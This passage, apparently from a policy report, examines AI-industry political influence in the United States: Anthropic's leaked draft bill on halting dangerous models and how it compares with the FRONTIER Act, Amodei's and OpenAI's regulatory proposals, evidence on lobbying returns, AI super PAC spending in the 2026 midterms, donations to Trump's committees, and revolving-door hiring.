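Most of the draft concerns the duties of developers, who would have to adopt safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to Commerce. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, in return, the bill would override state and local rules on public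 risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

The figures of $1 billion and 50 people resemble those in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and plan for, and it gives the state no power to block a model, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene. A low bar makes sense for a duty to consider a danger, but it is much harder to prove before release that a danger is imminent, especially when the harm depends on what an unknown attacker will do with the model.

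The Disclosure Act requires Anthropic to list the subjects it lobbied on but not to attach the text it handed out, so the public learned of the draft's contents through a leak.

### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House that summer. The comparison below draws on press accounts of Anthropic's draft, Crowell & Moring's description of the House bill, and assessments by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* opposes the draft and quotes Bullock's milder view of it.

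| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three listed causes | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Power to write detailed rules | Almost none | Very strong |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Weaker preemption; by November Trahan wanted stricter state laws to survive |
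| Transparency | Stronger | Weaker |
| Auditors | Work on a continuing basis, with better access to information | Less specific on both points |

The power to write rules may matter as much as the power to stop a model. Methods for testing AI change within months, but Congress seldom amends technical statutes quickly. If the Commerce Department can write binding rules, it can update the tests itself. Otherwise, a company could comply for years with tests that no longer detect anything important. But rulemaking gives more discretion to an agency that companies already lobby.

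Critics objected most to the restrictions on government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The Commerce Department did not need a judge's approval for its June order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the draft it probably would have needed it, unless the courts decided that the ban on acting alone did not cover export controls. Mowshowitz also objected to the timing, because he thought Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to displace the most important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

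Bullock thought Anthropic deserved some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill, since other developers had not proposed one, but he wanted new bills to go further than the FRONTIER Act. He saw one good argument for the weaker clauses, which is that rulemaking and emergency shutdown are the powers a president hostile to a particular company could most easily abuse. That risk is a practical concern for Anthropic, given its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

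It is unclear whether a judge would make much difference. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so a court requirement need not be slow. Trial judges in Washington are bound by the D.C. Circuit, which deferred to the government on national security in Anthropic's own case. A judge who followed that example might approve most requests, and the clause would then be less dangerous than critics fear and less protective than Anthropic may hope. The government would still have to put its evidence in writing before acting, which Anthropic says it did not do in June.

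As a compromise, Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately for a few days but require a judge's approval for a longer suspension. Title 41 already lets an agency act first in urgent procurement cases.

Legislators could easily have written the clauses on evaluators and incident reports without the sponsor's help, and both appear in other proposals. They seem less likely to have come up on their own with the rule that no other officer of the government may suspend a model, whatever that officer knows. That clause most clearly reflects Anthropic's experience.

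Anthropic told Reuters that the draft followed a policy framework it had published earlier in the year. That framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "surgical" preemption limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the dispute was partly over whether the draft counted as a strong law. Four days after the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

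### Amodei's November proposals and OpenAI's requests

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

1. Developers must assess risks, including those from models they train or use only internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test and audit the models.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
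4. Developers must wait before using a powerful new model to build its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) gives the period as 60 to 90 days.
5. The government may block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept pace.

The fifth element goes well beyond the October draft, under which the government would have to show an imminent risk of mass harm. Under the fifth element, the government could intervene if safeguards were inadequate, including during training. Amodei also reversed his position on the role of the states. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies that comply with the new rules to remain open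 to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness.

Amodei also asked Congress to pass three export control bills: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. He argues that if chip controls hold back China, American developers can move more carefully. He also has a commercial interest in the bills, because they would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Since the leak, safety advocates had attacked the draft, Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq, and Democrats, who mostly resist overriding state laws, had won Congress. It is impossible to tell from the timing which of these events mattered, or whether Amodei had always wanted more than his policy staff thought Congress would pass.

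Amodei's proposals are an outline rather than a bill. Mowshowitz welcomed most of them but doubted that risk reports and audits would bind a company determined to get round them. Anthropic's conduct shows how much the details matter. It plans to try a waiting period of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. However, Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice.

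Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for AI regulation met opposition from two sides. In the conservative National Review, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On the left, Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, responded by promoting his own bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

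OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though in March 2025 it offered the government its cooperation in exchange for relief from regulation, according to Exame. In 2026 it published a blueprint for federal rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, OpenAI asks for a stronger CAISI, which would be the government's main body for evaluating frontier models, and a national strategy on computing power, biological defence and cybersecurity. The blueprint would also require evaluations of severe risks and comparable transparency reports. The think tank mainly criticises OpenAI for presenting these proposals as a list when several depend on others that must come first. For instance, if a law required comparable reports before anyone had agreed on common tests, nobody could compare the reports.

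### Whether lobbying works

Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that Washington's light touch was a result of the lobbying offensive. She also said the industry had resoundingly lost its fight to stop states from regulating AI, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Research on lobbying suggests why both could happen. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that policy did not change on most of them and that the side with more money did not reliably win. Lobbyists who defend existing policy have the easier job. An industry that wants no federal AI law therefore has the advantage, but one that wants Congress to abolish state laws has to get a bill passed.

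Some studies report very high returns on lobbying. In 2009 Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz estimated that companies that had lobbied for a temporary American tax cut on profits held abroad saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. But the estimate counts the whole tax saving as a return on lobbying. Some of the companies would have saved the money even if they had left the lobbying to others, and Congress might have passed the cut without any lobbying.

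In a 2016 study, the economist Karam Kang collected the federal energy bills of 2007 and 2008 and energy companies' lobbying on them. She then estimated a model in which companies on opposing sides choose how much to spend, knowing that spending shifts a policy's chance of becoming law. The effect on that chance was statistically significant but very small, yet the average return on lobbying was over 130%. The results depend on the model's assumptions about how companies choose, and energy companies in 2007 differ from AI developers in 2026. Still, the study shows how lobbying can be a good investment even if it hardly ever decides the outcome.

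Suppose that an AI company has annual revenue of $47 billion, as Anthropic did in May 2026, and that Congress is considering an emergency shutdown clause. If the government used the clause to suspend some of the company's models for 18 days, the length of the June order, and this cut the company's sales by a fifth during that time, the company would lose about $460 million in revenue (47 billion × 18/365 × 0.2). Suppose also that the clause has a 20% chance of becoming law, and that the company expects one such suspension if it does.

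The company spends $2.11 million, Anthropic's entire third-quarter total, on lobbying against the clause. It breaks even if this lowers the clause's chances by 0.46 percentage points (2.11 ÷ 460). If the chances fall by one point, from 20% to 19%, the company saves $4.6 million on average, more than twice what it spent. If it expected only a one-in-four chance of a suspension, the break-even point would be a drop of about 1.8 points.

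Outsiders could not detect a one-point change in the success rate of bills. To tell a 19% success rate from a 20% one with ordinary statistical confidence, a researcher would need roughly 25,000 bills that companies had lobbied against and as many comparable bills that they had not. But the Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress.

The example may also make lobbying look too effective. If $2 million bought a point on a clause worth hundreds of millions, AI companies would have good reason to spend far more than they do. Perhaps an extra million has little effect once a legislator has heard the argument, or opponents cancel part of the effect. AI companies do have well-funded opponents, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies and paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according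 to Bloomberg Government.

A company can also spend more on lobbying because it is losing a dispute. Anthropic's lobbying grew fastest while it was fighting the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, so simply comparing spending with results would make lobbying look harmful to the companies that pay for it.

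## Campaign money from the AI industry

Campaign donors can help choose the officials lobbyists have to work with. American law treats a donation to a candidate very differently from a donation to a group that supports the candidate.

An individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, counting the primary and general elections separately, according to PolicyRisk. Companies may not give to candidates. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. If it plans an advertisement with a campaign, the law counts the cost as a contribution to that campaign. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled on contribution limits in *SpeechNow*. As the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election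 Campaigns* explains, the court reasoned that independent spending creates no risk of corruption, so the government has no anti-corruption reason to limit gifts to groups that only spend independently.

A super PAC must report its donors and its election advertisements to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so the public can learn more about it than about a company's lobbying.

### Hidden donors and hidden vendors

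The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that even a complete FEC report may not reveal where the money started. Nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code need not name their donors, so when one gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names only the nonprofit. A donor can also give through a company, which is illegal if the purpose is to hide who is giving. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center alleges that unknown people used Ardleigh Impact Corporation, registered in Delaware in 2023, to give over $2.5 million to six federal committees, none of them an AI group.

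A new committee can also spend before it has to name its donors. Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, began running advertisements in mid-October 2026 and spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate. When consulted on 1 December, Transformer's tracker *Building the Future* (2026) covered the committee's donations only up to 30 September and showed none.

In the largest AI network, Leading the Future, the Delaware companies receive money instead of giving it. Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC in May that two of the network's super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, paid almost everything they spent to two companies registered in Delaware on the same day in October 2025. Both companies had mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. The super PACs reported paying them for services as varied as television advertising, text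 messages and banking fees. The Intercept reported that the companies had received over $30 million by late October, and the two sums in Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), add up to $38.7 million.

Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies only pass the money on, so the super PACs must name the firms that do the work. Those names matter because a consultant who works for both a super PAC and a candidate could help them coordinate illegally. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. In late October the FEC had too few commissioners to act on the complaint.

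### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. It backs friendly candidates in both parties, Republicans through American Mission and Democrats through Think Big. It copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist.

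Published totals for the network's donations differ widely. Campaign Legal Center's complaint puts them at over $125 million, which includes $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker, uses FEC data and lists $75.1 million for the lead super PAC. That matches the complaint's list without the firm's $50 million, so the complaint probably counts the same gifts twice, once under the firm's name and once under its owners'. The super PAC's own filing supports the lower figure. Leading the Future (2026) reported $50.3 million in receipts for 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) adds $25 million for the first quarter of 2026.

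The network claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Pledges may explain part of the gap, and so may gifts to its nonprofit, Build American AI, though outsiders cannot check those gifts.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It supports stricter safeguards and opposes a federal law that would freeze state regulation without adequate protections to replace it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but the condition has limited force because a group that receives money for public education can spend more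 of its other money on campaigns. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

The table compares the two networks. The FEC figures come from Citation Needed and run to 22 November for Leading the Future and 22 October for Public First. The other totals and the election results come from an early November Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

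| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC receipts (FEC) | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates (FEC) | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Total midterm spending (Bloomberg) | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| New York's 12th District (FEC) | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

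The FEC spending figures cover only money that openly supports or opposes a federal candidate. They leave out spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. They also leave out office costs and nonprofits' advertisements about AI policy. These omissions could explain much of the gap for Leading the Future. For Public First, the gap is about $40 million, and nobody outside the group can verify most of it. FEC data are the better basis for comparing the networks' campaigns, although they understate what each spent on politics.

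### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future attacked him, and Public First supported him. He finished second to Micah Lasher in the June primary.

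The press generally put Public First's spending at about $15 million, while the FEC data show $13.2 million. Other groups also supported Bores, and Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* counts $19.2 million spent for him and $8.2 million against him by all AI and cryptocurrency committees. The $8.2 million equals the most that about 2,300 people could give directly to a candidate for one election.

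Bores's side therefore spent more and lost, though he might have won without the attacks. The result is only weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again. A week after the primary, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group, which opposes Leading the Future, had received $20 million of the $80 million in ten days. The group attributed this to a backlash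 against pro-industry spending.

### Why win rates say little

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of their races, compared with 59% for those backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted, so its final rate may be higher. The figure also leaves out the network's largest campaign, because that campaign opposed a candidate, Bores, rather than supporting one.

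A super PAC can easily achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Suppose one backs 45 candidates in seats their party wins 95% of the time, and three in evenly balanced races. It should expect about 44 winners out of 48 (45 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.5) even if its advertisements never change a vote, and Leading the Future's win rate was no higher than that.

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had then spent $7.4 million on general elections, of which 31%, or about $2.3 million, went to competitive contests. The only competitive race it spent on was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. By the end of the campaign it had spent $5.2 million on her, according to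 FEC data, though press counts range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere.

Primaries offer better evidence because many congressional seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who wins. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, according to Sledge. Advertising may also work better in primaries. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in general elections persuaded almost nobody on average, while primary voters, who cannot choose by party, were easier to persuade.

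White's *Election results* assesses AI and cryptocurrency spending in the primaries for 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side. They therefore tended to do better where they spent less, as they would if they gave modest sums to favourites. In some primaries they also spent on both sides, so part of the money was bound to be on the losing side. Measuring the spending's influence would require comparing each result with a forecast made before the spending began.

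### Whether the money deters legislators

Another theory is that the money mainly influences candidates other than those it targets. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that White told NPR before the New York primary that one junior member would hardly affect AI legislation, but that the super PACs were "sending a message to other candidates". Fairshake had used the same method in 2024, spending against a few opponents and supporting allies in both parties.

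Suppose a legislator expects a modest gain in popularity from sponsoring an AI safety bill but sees a 10% chance of an $8 million attack in the next primary. The legislator may drop the bill, and the super PAC would then get its way without spending anything on that race. One well-publicized defeat could deter hundreds of legislators in this way.

The threat works only if legislators expect the network to carry it out. FEC data show that nearly all of Leading the Future's spending against federal candidates went toward opposing Bores, who wrote a state AI law and lost his race. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote the best-known AI laws in California and Colorado, also ran for Congress in 2026. Both won with help from Public First, and Leading the Future spent no significant amount against them.

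Candidates the network supported did not always take its side either. Donalds supported state AI regulation after the network spent over $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness, but he may have held that view already.

Voters were hostile to the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. A survey of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC, though Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, commissioned the survey. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, argued that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending.

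The exit poll shows what voters thought of AI but not how many based their vote on it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned against data centres and won, but Democrats also won elsewhere that year. Public opinion would weaken the deterrent most in general elections. Primaries have fewer voters, and a large advertising campaign can still shape how they see a little-known candidate, often without mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission advertisement that called Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China.

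The deterrent does not have to reach many people to stop a federal law. Even if all 56 Democratic senators vote for an AI safety bill, they will usually need four of the 44 Republicans to reach 60 votes, so Leading the Future needs to keep 41 Republicans opposed. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, emphasized the 60-vote requirement after the election. But the network most wants a federal law that overrides state laws, and the same requirement makes that hard to pass.

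The midterms therefore count against the claim that AI money can make voters reject regulation, but they leave largely untested whether it deters legislators from proposing regulation, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. Researchers could look for signs of deterrence by checking whether members who expect a difficult primary in 2028 sponsored fewer AI bills after Bores's defeat than members who do not. At least some members continued to pursue regulation, since Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act remained alive in November. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more attacks on the scale of the one in New York.

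### Gifts to the president's committees

MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, raised $200 million in the eight months after his re-election, almost all from people and companies that gave $1 million or more, according to the Brennan Center (2025). Since the Constitution bars Trump from running again, these donors may have wanted to help Republicans in Congress, or to please a president with unusually wide discretion over their businesses.

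AI executives were among the larger donors. The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. Together with their gifts to Leading the Future, this matches the $50 million that Miller and colleagues attribute to them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, counts another $6 million from AI corporations. Sam Altman, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to the separate committee that paid for Trump's 2025 inauguration. Elon Musk, whose interests in government go well beyond AI, spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections as a whole.

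Trump has said of MAGA Inc.'s funds, "This is my money that I control." Campaign Legal Center (2026) argues in a September complaint that this amounts to admitting a serious violation, because federal law bars officeholders from controlling unlimited donations. The committee held just over $400 million at the time. If Trump does control the money, the reasoning in *SpeechNow* does not apply, because the court assumed that the politician had no say over it. A donor would in effect be giving an unlimited sum to the official who decides the donor's case.

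The public record shows how much donors gave and when, but not what they asked for. In December 2025 Trump signed the order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which is close to Leading the Future's main aim. However, his administration had opposed state AI rules since at least that July, before the Brockmans' gift, so the order is poor evidence that the gift changed his mind. Other events suggest that donations give donors only limited protection. Musk spent over $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, but when the two quarrelled the following June, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' government contracts. In October 2025 NBC News reported that Leading the Future had irritated the White House, partly because it planned to support Democrats as well.

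Research on Congress suggests that donors are more likely to get a hearing than to get a particular decision. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the group described the attendees as donors rather than constituents. A president may behave differently, and $25 million is far more than those donors gave.

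Some donors may give mainly to avoid being singled out. If that works, nothing happens to them, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company bought protection or was never in danger. Comparing donors with non-donors helps only a little. Anthropic, whose employees financed Public First, faced two federal actions in 2026, but it had also publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, which could by itself explain the first.

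## The revolving door between government and AI companies

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry those posts affect. For example, a White House adviser may join an AI developer, or an investor in AI companies may become a White House adviser. A company may get a meeting with an official through an employee the official already knows, just as it may through a donation.

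The revolving door differs from a conflict of interest, in which an official's decision can affect the official's own finances or those of close family. An engineer who leaves an AI developer for CAISI, the government body that tests models, and keeps her shares has a conflict of interest whenever she tests that developer's models. If she sells the shares, the conflict ends, but she still has friends at the company, probably holds some of its assumptions and may hope to return. Someone who has never worked in the industry can also have a conflict of interest, for example if her husband owns Nvidia shares.

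### The rules on leaving and entering government

American law mostly restricts whom former officials may contact, not where they may work. Section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute, permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government for an employer about a particular contract, licence or investigation that they worked on substantially in office. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency about anything, and cabinet members and the top White House aides must wait two. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one.

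A former official can still join the company the day after leaving government and tell colleagues whom to call and what to say. The statute also lets former officials share purely scientific or technical information with the government under procedures the agency accepts. That exception could matter for AI because a technical briefing on what a model can do may also be the company's best argument.

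Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic, which the revolving-door rules allow. If she worked on the Anthropic agreement herself, they permanently bar her from lobbying the government about it on the company's behalf. Any one-year ban on lobbying her old agency has expired.

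For a year, federal ethics regulations require people entering government to stay out of any specific case involving a former employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. President Biden made his appointees pledge to stay out for two years. The pledge also covered regulations that directly affected a former employer. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring the pledge.

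The one-year rule does not cover general policy, so someone who left OpenAI last month may help design a testing programme for all developers. They normally may not do so if they still own OpenAI shares, because the separate conflict-of-interest law also covers policies aimed at a small group of companies.

### What former officials know and whom they know

Companies may hire former officials for their knowledge of policy and procedure or for their contacts. A high salary could reflect either, so researchers have looked for events that change a person's contacts but not their knowledge.

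*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) uses politicians' departures from Congress to separate the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their knowledge. When a senator retires, a lobbyist who once worked for them knows as much as before but can no longer offer clients a route to someone in office. The paper matches lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with records of congressional employment, and compares the revenue of lobbyists whose former boss left Congress with that of former staffers whose boss stayed, allowing for changes in the fortunes of each party and chamber.

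Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. For the median former staffer, this was a loss of about $182,000 a year in contracts, though not necessarily in salary. Revenue fell within six months of the departure, with no earlier decline, and was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator sat on Appropriations. They detected no loss for lobbyists whose politicians sat on neither of the main budget committees.

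The Senate result rests on only 88 lobbyists, but their knowledge alone can't easily explain the pattern. The result may not apply to most of the people AI companies hire from government, who come from the executive branch. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues warn that former agency staff may rely more on expertise.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked mainly on a few issues. When politicians moved to new committees, their connected lobbyists tended to follow them into the new subjects. For example, a health lobbyist might take up defence because a connected legislator had moved to a defence committee.

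Expertise mattered too. About 17% of the nonspecialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians seem more willing to hear from lobbyists of the other party who know the subject. A lobbying contract nonetheless cost only 3 to 5% more if the team included a relevant specialist, compared with 8 to 10% more if it included someone with a relevant connection. White House experience raised an individual lobbyist's value by 12 to 15%, but former White House aides have both knowledge and contacts, so the premium could reflect either or both.

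These prices reflect what clients thought they were buying, but they don't measure whether clients got better policy. Knowledge may also be worth more in AI than in the industries that dominated lobbying before 2008, because few people have tested a frontier model.

### Who has moved

The table lists moves that bear on frontier AI.

| Person | Earlier post | Later post | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
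| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council, under Biden | Anthropic, national security team | 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute, under Biden | Anthropic, head of Beneficial Deployments | 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic, board of directors | February 2026 |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser under Trump | OpenAI, head of strategic futures | June 2026 |
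| Jessica Schumer | Chief of staff, Council of Economic Advisers, under Obama | OpenAI, lead for government outreach | September 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 2025 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz, venture capital firm | White House senior adviser on AI | 2025, until mid-2026 |
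| Scott Kupor | Andreessen Horowitz | Director, Office of Personnel Management | 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic researcher | Director, CAISI | April 2026, for a few days |

The Daily Beast, The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) report the Anthropic hires. Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, and Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* cover Ball. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* covers Schumer, the daughter of a Democratic senator. Meta has also hired former officials. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, was a deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, and Dina Powell McCormick, whom it appointed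 president in January 2026, was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

Some of this hiring follows shifts in political power, as the research on contacts would predict. OpenAI hired Schumer as Democrats became more likely to win the House, which would make subpoenas and hearings more likely, and the Washington Examiner reports similar moves by other technology companies. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has counted 98 senior Biden officials who went to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It thinks the companies are preparing for a possible future Democratic administration. But it acknowledges that some officials may have left because the Trump administration was cutting the civil service, so the count may overstate how many the companies recruited away from government.

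Investors have also moved into the White House. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the main donors to the super PAC Leading the Future, and he worked alongside David Sacks, another venture capitalist. Both men have since left their posts, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who worked with both on overriding state AI laws, as continuing their work. In October Trump put Kupor, who had also worked at Andreessen Horowitz, on his new Super Intelligence Force, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

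Critics have accused the Biden administration of similar ties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Jason Matheny brought in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. A shared funder is not enough to make this a conflict of interest, as some critics call it, because the officials would have needed a financial stake of their own in the result.

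### Collin Burns's few days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a science administrator from Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on why Burns lost the position. The only reason quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) is a Commerce official's statement that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A basic check would have revealed this, since Burns listed the job on his LinkedIn profile. The Post's explanation still fits the timing better than the official's, because nothing else about Burns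 is known to have changed in those few days.

Fall resigned abruptly in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director. In October the White House planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned change to poor coordination with Commerce. It would give Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, more say over the centre, even though the administration had turned away a director who had recently worked for a developer.

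### Whether Biden-era hires turned the administration against Anthropic

Research on lobbyists suggests that contacts lose value when the other party takes power. Bertrand and colleagues found that Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones in the first year of George W. Bush's second term. A stronger claim about Anthropic is that its contacts harmed it, because hiring Biden's officials made Trump's officials hostile.

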